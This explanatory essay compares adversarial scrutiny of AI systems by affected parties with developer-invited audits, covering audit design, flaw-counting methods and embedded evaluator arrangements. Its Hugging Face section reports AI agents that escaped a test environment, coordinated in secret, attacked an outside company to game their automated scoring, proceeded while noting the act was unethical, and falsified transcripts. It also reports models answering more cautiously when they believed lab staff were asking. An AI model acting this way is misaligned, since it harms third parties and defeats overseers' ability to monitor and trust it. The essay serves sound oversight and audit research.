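# Adversarial scrutiny of AI systems by affected parties

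## What is being compared and how to measure it

Adversarial scrutiny of an AI system is examination by someone who benefits if a flaw is found, such as a defense lawyer questioning forensic software or a company testing a competitor's model. In most outside checks of AI systems, however, the developer invites the examiner and the two agree on terms. The question is whether people with a reason to find fault, given access they usually lack, find more real flaws than invited examiners do.

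In 2020 pymetrics, a startup that scores job candidates on how they play a set of computer games, paid Northeastern University to audit its software. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes the audit. The auditors read the source code and fed the system doctored training data, trying to produce a biased model that would pass the company's fairness test. They could not, and concluded that the test worked as the company claimed. They had agreed beforehand not to question the choice of test, a US rule of thumb that the pass rate of the lowest-passing demographic group should be at least four-fifths that of the highest.

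The other case began in January 2016, when Arkansas started using an algorithm instead of a nurse's judgment to set home-care hours for elderly and disabled people. Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old with advanced dementia and a feeding tube, lost 11 of her 46 weekly hours. Legal Aid of Arkansas, a nonprofit law firm, sued on her behalf. During the trial, the algorithm's inventor found that the state's software had put Jacobs in a milder category than it should have, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016). The Markup (2020) reported that litigation also revealed that the vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, an error that cut hours for hundreds of people. A state judge later ordered Arkansas to stop using the formula, which covered about 8,000 people. According to Associated Press (2018), the ground was inadequate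 public notice, not the coding error.

The hired auditors found the system sound, but the lawyers exposed a serious fault. We can infer very little from this about which kind of review works better, and most of this section is about why.

### The terms

An *affected party* is a person, group or organisation that bears the consequences of a system's errors, or someone acting for them. Jacobs and her lawyers were all affected parties. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, includes workers and unions among the affected parties that need access to AI systems to evaluate them. A *challenger* is anyone who carries out adversarial scrutiny: an affected party, its lawyer or expert, a tester acting for a group, or a rival developer.

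A *cooperative audit* is an outside examination in which the auditor and the developer agree on scope, access and publication terms. Wilson and colleagues introduced the phrase because their work fitted neither of the usual categories, since they were not employees of pymetrics but had seen its private code.

*Protected access* means access beyond the public product, with legal cover for the challenger and safeguards for the developer's secrets. According to NTIA, researchers may face claims of copyright infringement or breach of contract, developers may lose trade secrets, and the people in the data may lose privacy. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) recounts one legal threat, a cease-and-desist order sent to New York University researchers who were studying how Facebook delivers advertisements.

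In a legal *adversarial procedure*, opposed parties gather and present the evidence and a neutral person decides. In an *inquisitorial procedure*, a neutral official directs the gathering of evidence. US criminal courts are adversarial, and *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) says that defense counsel should probe the prosecution's software as "zealous advocates" and not as neutral inquisitors. A cooperative audit looks more like the inquisitorial model, since one supposedly neutral examiner does all the searching. The likeness is loose, because the examiner negotiates the scope of the audit with the audited party, which an investigating magistrate does not do with a suspect.

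### Independence is not opposition

Independence means having no tie to the developer, and opposition means gaining from finding fault. An examiner can have either one without the other, though people often confuse the two.

A government inspector on a fixed salary is independent and has no stake in the result. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomized trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool rather than by the firms they audited. The trial is evidence that independence helps, but it does not show what opposition would have added, because changing who paid the auditors did not make them the firms' opponents.

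It is also common for testers to oppose a developer without being independent of it. Freelancers whom a developer pays for each valid flaw gain by finding flaws, but the developer still writes the rules. Red teams, groups assigned to make a system fail, are harder to classify. Their methods are deliberately hostile, but under the working definition in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) they typically operate "with developer collaboration", and whether a tester gains by succeeding depends on the contract.

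Some reviews have neither property. Abebe and colleagues looked at eight published validation studies of TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples. The chief executive of the company that makes it co-authored seven of them and was thanked for his comments in the eighth.

Opposition also has a drawback, because challengers have a strong incentive to call a harmless quirk a defect and no incentive to volunteer evidence that the system works. The pymetrics auditors were able to publish a favorable result and did so, while Jacobs's lawyers had no such result to offer and no duty to look for one.

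### Four differences at once

Cooperative auditors and challengers usually differ in motive, access, resources and freedom to publish, all at the same time.

The people with the most motive to find faults in an AI system tend to have the least access to it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) sets out who audits AI systems and what each group typically sees. A company's own teams see the internals, trusted third parties get a partial view, and outside researchers, civil society groups and users can only send inputs and read outputs. Lawsuits are an exception, because a court can compel disclosure to the people most eager to find faults.

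Resources vary just as much. Pymetrics gave the university a grant and supplied the computing power, while Legal Aid of Arkansas serves clients who cannot pay. Resources affect how many flaws are found, whatever the motive, because red teams with limited access or resources frequently miss bugs, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The number of attack rounds and the tools available to the model also change what a red team finds.

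Reviews also differ in whether their findings become public. The pymetrics auditors kept the right to publish unfavorable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem privately. Raji and colleagues report that HireVue, another seller of hiring software, controlled the scope of its audit and publicized the results through its own public relations channels. Findings at trial mostly enter the public record, unless a protective order or a settlement keeps them out.

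Suppose challengers exposed twice as many flaws as auditors across some set of systems. Motive might explain the difference, but so might a court order that gave them access to the source code, a larger budget for experts, or their freedom to publish. To isolate motive, an experimenter would have to give both groups the same system, access, budget and right to publish, and vary only what they earn for finding flaws.

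Challengers and auditors need to be compared on the same system, because the systems they examine may otherwise differ in quality. Lawsuits start where somebody has already been hurt, whereas a company that volunteers for an audit probably expects to pass. Raji and colleagues cite a study of nursing homes in which complaints predicted how the homes performed at later inspections. If AI complaints are similarly informative, challengers start with worse systems and would find more problems even if they searched no better than auditors.

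### Looking, finding, disclosing

A simple accounting helps to keep these things apart. For any particular flaw over some fixed period:

P(becomes known) = P(someone looks) × P(found, given looking) × P(disclosed, given found)

The last two factors come from financial auditing. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, quotes the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo's 1981 definition of audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach and reports it. Company accounts are audited on a schedule, so this definition can assume that someone looks. We can't assume that for AI systems, so the first factor covers whether anyone looks.

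The numbers in this table are invented. They describe a single flaw that falls within the scope of a cooperative audit.

| Reviewer | Looks | Found, given looking | Disclosed, given found | Becomes known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperative auditor | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.150 |
| Challenger using the public product | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.072 |
| Challenger with protected access | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.144 |

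The auditor is about twice as likely to expose this flaw as a challenger who has only the public product. Giving the challenger protected access closes nearly all of the gap without changing their motive. If the flaw is outside the agreed scope, the auditor's chance of looking drops from 0.50 to 0.05, and the overall chance that the auditor exposes it falls to 0.015. Even the challenger with only the public product is then almost five times as likely to expose it, so which reviewer works better depends on where the flaws are.

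The auditor and the challenger with the public product can both examine the system. If they do, and their chances of success are independent, the in-scope flaw becomes known with probability 1 − (0.850 × 0.928), or about 0.21. For policy, it may be more useful to measure how much a challenger adds to existing audits than which of the two performs better alone.

The first factor, whether anyone looks for a problem, is easy to forget because a failure to look leaves no trace. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a neutral body, regularly tested commercial facial recognition systems but did not measure differences between demographic groups before 2019. Raji and colleagues credit an outside audit, Gender Shades, with prompting the change. The agency's tests then showed that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

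### What "more flaws" can mean

Even with the reviewers on equal terms, someone has to decide what counts as one flaw. The Arkansas error could count as one flaw (the vendor mishandled some diagnoses), two (one each for diabetes and cerebral palsy) or hundreds (one for each person who lost hours of care).

Counting *verified flaws*, which someone other than the finder has confirmed, is better than counting reports, which rewards whoever files the most. The comparison should also cover how severe the flaws are, whether the developer already knew of them, how much effort they took to find, and how many false alarms came with them. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores automated testers in roughly this way. Its measures include unique validated flaws per unit of time, severity, novelty, whether a flaw can be triggered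 again, and a false-positive rate that experts estimate from a sample.

These measures can produce different rankings. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a challenger files 40 reports and an auditor files 12, and that each report takes a day to check. The checkers confirm 10 of the challenger's reports and 9 of the auditor's. The challenger is far ahead on raw reports, but the auditor's reports take less checking time per verified flaw, at 1.3 days against 4. If 6 of the challenger's verified flaws are both severe and new, against 2 of the auditor's, the two are nearly tied on checking time per severe, new flaw, at 6.7 days for the challenger and 6 for the auditor.

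Verification can itself be contested. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, discriminated against Black defendants because its false positive rates differed by race. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another standard, calibration, which means that a given score carries the same risk in each group. Vadlamani and colleagues note that an auditing tool could validate both claims, since each side used its own definition of fairness. A neutral checker would first have needed a standard of fairness.

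Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get past a model's safeguards. Comparing these rates across teams may be misleading. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats it as an open question under what conditions such rates measure a system's safety at all. A rate from one team's chosen attacks is also not a count of distinct flaws.

### Estimating the flaws nobody found

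Finding 20 flaws is impressive if the system has 25 but poor if it has 500, so judging the result requires an estimate of the total. Biologists estimate animal populations using *capture-recapture*. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and see how many are marked. In software, the flaws one team finds serve as the marked animals.

Say the first team finds n1 flaws, the second finds n2, and m flaws appear on both lists. If the second team's finds are a fair sample of all N flaws, the share of them that the first team also found should match the first team's share of the total. That is, m / n2 = n1 / N, which rearranges to

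N = n1 × n2 / m

With 20 flaws, 15 flaws and 6 in common, the estimated total is N = 20 × 15 / 6 = 50. The teams have found 29 distinct flaws, so about 21 remain. The overlap also provides an estimate of the middle factor in the accounting above, since the first team found 6 of the second team's 15 flaws (40%) and the second found 6 of the first's 20 (30%). *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* applies a small-sample correction to patient registers, (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which would lower the estimated total here to 47.

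The method requires the set of flaws to stay the same, so it does not work if the developer patches the system between the two reviews. Someone must also judge correctly when two reports describe the same flaw. The method also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, and this assumption fails most predictably.

Suppose a system has 130 flaws, 10 easy to find and 120 hard. The first team finds 8 easy flaws and 12 hard ones, and the second finds 6 easy and 9 hard. If the teams work separately, the expected overlap is 10 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 4.8 easy flaws and 120 × 0.1 × 0.075 = 0.9 hard ones, for a total of 5.7, which rounds to 6. The tallies are the same as before, 20 and 15 with 6 in common, so the formula still gives 50. This estimate is 80 too low because both teams found many of the same easy flaws, and a larger overlap makes the formula's estimate smaller.

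In general, if p1 and p2 are the two teams' chances of finding a given flaw, the estimate comes out at roughly

N × (mean p1 × mean p2) / (mean p1 × mean p2 + covariance of p1 and p2)

The covariance is positive when flaws that are easy for one team are easy for the other, and the estimate then falls below N.

*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested this on real inspections. Software professionals at a NASA center had searched requirements documents for defects, and the researchers already knew how many there were (29 in a specification for a cash machine, for example). The estimates were generally too low. No version of the method was accurate enough to use with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more, versions that allowed for some defects being harder to find than others had a median error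 of 5% to 16%.

These problems may not be apparent from the output. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used three incomplete logs to estimate how many actions an AI agent had taken. When simulated record loss was a fifth higher for actions that one log could not record, the 95% confidence interval contained the true number in only about 19% of trials, yet it was barely wider than before. Matching records by what an action did, without an exact identifier, also made the interval less reliable, which matters here because reports of AI flaws rarely include exact identifiers. In one environment, the interval contained the true number 40% of the time, compared with 95% when records were matched exactly.

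For two similar teams, 50 is best read as a rough minimum. For an auditor paired with a challenger, it is unclear whether the estimate is too low or too high. If the auditor searches inside an agreed scope and the challenger searches mostly outside it, few of their findings will overlap and the estimate will be too high. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes both errors in disease registers and recommends using at least three sources, because it is impossible to tell from two lists alone whether they depend on each other.

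An older approach needs no second team. Someone plants known defects in the software, and the share of them that a reviewer catches is used to estimate the share of real defects caught. Briand and colleagues report the standard objection that planted defects tend to be much easier to find than real ones. This makes the reviewer look more thorough than they were, so the estimated number of real defects is again too low.

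## How cooperative audits work and what limits them

In a cooperative audit, the developer usually selects an auditor, agrees with the auditor on who pays and what the scope is, and grants access. The auditor then tests the system, the developer reviews a draft report, and one of them publishes it. A flaw can be missed or left out at any step, and the developer has a say in nearly every one.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out who decides what in one cooperative audit. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed in November 2026 to spend six weeks inside OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, assessing how well the company's own tests catch deception and similar behavior in its models.

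### Selection and payment

OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who works on site, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are ordinary precautions. Companies probably limit scrutiny more when they choose which auditors to invite. They may never invite an auditor known for finding problems, and nobody keeps a record of the auditors they chose not to invite.

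The best evidence on payment is a trial of environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Raji and colleagues cite. Gujarat required many industrial plants to have outside audits of their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the trial, which covered 473 of these plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had a sample of the readings repeated. In the second year, the researchers also paid these auditors more for accurate work. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

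Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed group were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the plants they audited cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations.

It is hard to tell whether the old auditors who wrongly reported passing figures hid failing measurements or never took any. The experiment also changed assignment, payment and checking together, so we can't say which change caused the improvement. Even so, neutral auditors in Gujarat, working on better terms, achieved much of the improvement that people might hope to get from adversarial ones.

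Some AI auditors deal with the payment problem by refusing money. Transluce takes none from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. An unpaid auditor still depends on the developer for the next invitation and may have other ties to it. Goodfire, which studies the internals of AI models, is another of OpenAI's invited assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among the protocols for assessors, which suggests that OpenAI also sees the problem.

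### Scope

HireVue hired mathematician Cathy O'Neil's consultancy to audit its interview-scoring software. In January 2021 the company announced the outcome and quoted the auditors as saying that its assessments "work as advertised" on fairness and bias. Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, read the audit and objected in *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable* (2021) that it covered one narrow use of the product. The auditors had not examined the facial analysis or the predictions of job performance that critics had attacked.

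Nothing in Engler's account suggests that the auditors did poor work on the part they examined, but they could not have found faults in the other parts. A job applicant who read the announcement would not have known about this limit. The pymetrics auditors accepted a similar limit when they agreed not to question the company's choice of fairness test, but they published it alongside their findings.

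### Access and testing

Transluce's staff will see selected internal tests, safety documents, a few models and many transcripts from earlier runs. They can request more during the audit, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. The auditor will miss a flaw if the evidence for it is in records they don't know to request.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors mainly need people to talk to. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as an auditor with none. He also thinks an audit team should match the development team role for role, because a team can't audit a job that none of its members understands.

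Even with good access, an auditor can run the wrong tests or run out of time. Unlike a factory chimney, an AI model can also react to the tester. Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce kept the tasks the same and varied who the model was supposedly talking to. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people they took for AI lab employees. If this pattern holds more widely, auditors who work on a lab's premises could see fewer faults than the public does, unless they disguise where the questions come from.

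Test questions can also leak, and a developer who knows them in advance can train a model to pass, perhaps without meaning to. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind staff on an arrangement meant to prevent this, in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

### Review and publication

OpenAI will receive Transluce's report before release and may ask for intellectual property and other non-public information to be redacted. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company also published principles for outside assessors, which include time to fix findings before publication. There is good reason for such a delay, since announcing an unrepaired security hole helps attackers. But if the auditor then reports only on the repaired system, the flaw never enters the public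 record, and other developers whose systems have the same flaw can't learn from it.

A review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives some idea of what the public can miss. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) was low as of July 2026. METR responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of safeguards or training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

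METR had also seen examples that do not appear in the public version, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers know that the missing examples are unflattering, but they have to take METR's word for how bad they are. Knowing this much is still much better than not knowing, and METR could report it only because it had inside access.

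### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models running as agents, which use software tools on their own. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face was the affected party, although it had not been looking for flaws in anyone's AI system.

The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face and informed the company on July 20, and went public on July 21. Hugging Face had therefore announced the damage three days before OpenAI detected the activity that led it to the cause.

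OpenAI had earlier chances to react. Around May 26, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and unauthorized internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a hacking evaluation, but the on-call responders said there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI took the system offline, repaired it and resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7. The events that led to the break-in began the next day. OpenAI says the significance of the agents' messages was not apparent to its incident response leaders at the time, and concedes that some early signals could have prompted it to react sooner.

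Hugging Face could see an intrusion on its own servers, but OpenAI held the records of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI let three outsiders read those records, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29, spent six days on its premises, published on August 26 and took no payment.

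The agreement set seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and had OpenAI meant to release them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the design of the hacking test contribute?

OpenAI requested the seventh question. The first six resemble questions that the investigators had proposed in an earlier outline for inquiries of this kind, but three topics from that outline are missing: whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior.

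The two sides also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. The alert of June 27 fell within the agreed dates, but none of the seven questions covered how OpenAI responded to it. The public knows about that alert because OpenAI chose to describe it. OpenAI says it brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but they advised OpenAI and did not report to the public.

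Within their limits, the investigators established a good deal, most of which Hugging Face could not have learned from its own servers. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the automated scoring worked. Agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but went ahead anyway.

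The quality of the evidence changed a lot over the six days. The original plan was for two days on site, and on the first two visits the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. This left gaps in their early drafts, and OpenAI invited them back twice to address those gaps. For the third visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

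To check how complete the set was, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They say that both return visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to expand and revise the report. If OpenAI had limited them to two days, they would have published a less detailed account and had no comparable way to check it.

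The investigators also could not question the internal model, which OpenAI said was no longer available to its own researchers either, or search the company's systems directly. Many transcripts were so long that the team gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also falsified small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications the team found were obvious tests, but the team may have missed subtler ones.

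The reading cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. Few affected parties could pay that much, and a cooperative auditor can avoid the cost only with the developer's help.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a high-level description of the scope and terms. In return, the investigators could say whether the redactions mattered. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text says so. One redaction noted in the text concerns how OpenAI trained and used the internal model, and the agreed scope had already left readers with little information about that. OpenAI also commented on the draft. In response, the investigators made corrections and adjusted its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, but an outsider cannot tell whether those edits softened the report.

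On September 9, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI why it had provided data for only a limited period and whether it had denied METR and Redwood anything they requested. These were fair questions, and the office did not depend on OpenAI for future invitations to investigate. METR and Redwood's investigation did well on its own seven questions. It was a much weaker check on OpenAI because the investigators had agreed not to examine the company's safeguards or its handling of the warnings, where it had the most to lose.

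### Embedded evaluators and the fight over scope

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Krywko reports that evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavorable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" the same day.

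Outsiders had been asking for something like this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that external testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, also argues that many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model, so a tester who sees only the model can't assess those risks.

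Critics worried that daily contact with staff would make evaluators less independent. Chiodo described auditors who get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays and then find it hard to criticize their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". She also expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial, whatever the contract says. Neither offered measurements, and the Gujarat experiment does not settle whether they are right, because it changed who chose and paid the auditors, not how friendly they were with the plants.

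Such access also depends on particular employees. That autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond their job mandates. They feared that the company might use their dismissal to justify giving auditors less access. OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

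OpenAI announced its first agreements on November 16. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of them from Apollo's perspective, and Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the others.

| Assessor | Agreed work | A notable limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone could detect it | Can report what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
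| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training by trial and reward | First phase confined to that one run |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training, using model internals | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's limit looks more serious in light of the July attack, in which an internal-only model did most of the damage. Under Transluce's terms, the August investigators could have published what they found about GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents, but very little about the other 95%. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company. Hugging Face would not have received the unredacted findings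 under the same terms.

Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, made the same complaint about the whole program in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

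Less than three weeks later, OpenAI and Apollo were disputing what the terms meant. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, quotes a social media post by Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, who wrote that OpenAI had taken the full scope of the assessment to be "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said the company was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued.

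The published plan gives some support to Chen's word "initial", since it divides Apollo's work into two stages. But even for the first stage, OpenAI had promised "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", in the plural, along with monitoring systems and records from training. If Meinke described the offer accurately, it fell short of the announcement as well as Altman's earlier promise. Nightingale reached that conclusion in a memo and added that the access was too limited to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to check. As of early December, the two sides were still negotiating.

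Apollo's agreement lets it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already said that the pilot fell below its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Transluce will also report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. The right to disclose such limits does not reveal flaws that narrow access has hidden, but it stops a company from presenting a partial audit as a complete one, as Engler accused HireVue of doing.

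### The case for cooperation

Outsiders can find some flaws only if the developer gives them access. OpenAI never released the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so a challenger with black-box access would have had nothing to test. Nor could such a challenger find behavior that appears during training and disappears before release, or a monitoring system that fails to alert anyone. Lawyers can sometimes force a company to hand over evidence of such flaws, but the process is slow and usually starts only after harm has occurred. Arkansas's home-care algorithm was still in litigation two years after the state adopted it, whereas the Hugging Face investigators published four weeks after they signed their agreement.

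People also tend to talk more freely to an invited auditor than to an opponent. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and described them as forthcoming. The conversations helped the investigators understand how OpenAI had assembled the data. Engineers questioned by a claimant's lawyer would probably say less, and their employer's lawyers would be in the room. Korbak and colleagues wrote that close communication with the outside team was "essential to building trust" in a sensitive case.

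A developer may want to hear about its flaws, too. OpenAI says it uses outside assessors partly to guard against "self-confirmation", and a company that fixes what an auditor finds may help its users more than a court judgment would. Invited auditors are not always lenient, either. Besides its October review, METR published a report in November on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development. NPR says the report prompted concern in the field, and some people responded by calling for new regulation.

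The main proposals for reform try to keep this access while reducing the developer's control over the auditor. AVERI, an auditing institute led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, launched in January 2026 with a framework called "Frontier AI Auditing", which has 47 co-authors. According to MINT Research, its central argument is that credible audits depend on deep, secure access to non-public information. The framework defines four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification that should withstand deception. Fixed levels would make it harder for a company to present a narrow audit as a thorough one.

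Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests a different change, in which a developer would state specific safety claims and evaluators would try to verify or falsify them and report the outcome publicly. Like a challenger, the evaluator would try to disprove each claim, but would gain nothing if a claim failed. The developer could also leave out claims it expects evaluators to disprove. Apollo concedes that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

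Legislators have started to take some of these choices away from developers. Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026, with AVERI's endorsement. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Under such a law, a company can no longer keep a flaw hidden by declining an audit. Audits were also mandatory for Gujarat's plants, but the auditors they hired still passed most of the violators, so the effectiveness of the Illinois audits will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors.

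## Economic models of opposed and neutral investigators

The researchers in Gujarat kept the auditors neutral and changed how they were paid. Economists have modeled the alternative, in which a decision-maker relies on parties who want opposite outcomes. Most of these models are about courts, and each derives people's behavior from assumptions about what they know, what they want and what searching costs them.

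### When rivals reveal everything

In the simplest case, the parties don't have to search for the facts because they already know them. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) models this case and assumes that parties can withhold a fact but cannot fake one. Suppose a developer and a rival both know that a hiring system passed seven tests and failed three. The developer shows a regulator the passes and the rival shows the failures, so the regulator has all ten results, even if it knows nothing about testing and suspects neither party. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, this requires that at least one party wants the truth known, whatever it is.

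If only the developer knows the results, the regulator has to be suspicious. A regulator who knows there were ten tests can treat every missing result as a failure, so the developer has no reason to hide a pass. Milgrom and Roberts found that sufficiently opposed interests can reduce or eliminate the need for this skepticism. In other settings, the decision-maker needs both competition and skepticism. For example, two rival vendors whose products share a defect may both prefer to keep quiet about it.

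Full disclosure also depends on low reporting costs. Emons and Fluet, in *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs*, made communication costly for each party and found that the parties typically withhold some information. A decision-maker can sometimes do better by barring one of them from reporting.

### Why two advocates can be cheaper than one investigator

Usually someone has to search for the evidence first, which takes effort. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) asks whether a decision-maker should hire one person to search both sides of a question or two people to search one side each. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the model so that the payments are easy to calculate.

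Suppose a regulator can tighten the rules for an AI system, loosen them or leave them alone. Evidence for only one of these changes justifies making it. If there is evidence for both or neither, the regulator leaves the rules alone. Looking for evidence for either change takes one search, which costs the searcher K = $12,000 in effort and finds evidence with probability x = 0.4. The regulator cannot prove how hard anyone searched or write a contract that depends on the evidence, so it can only tie pay to the final decision.

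An advocate for tightening wins if they find evidence and the other advocate does not, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The smallest prize that makes the search worthwhile is

K / [x(1 − x)] = $12,000 / 0.24 = $50,000

On average the advocate receives $12,000, exactly the cost of the effort. The same holds for the advocate on the other side.

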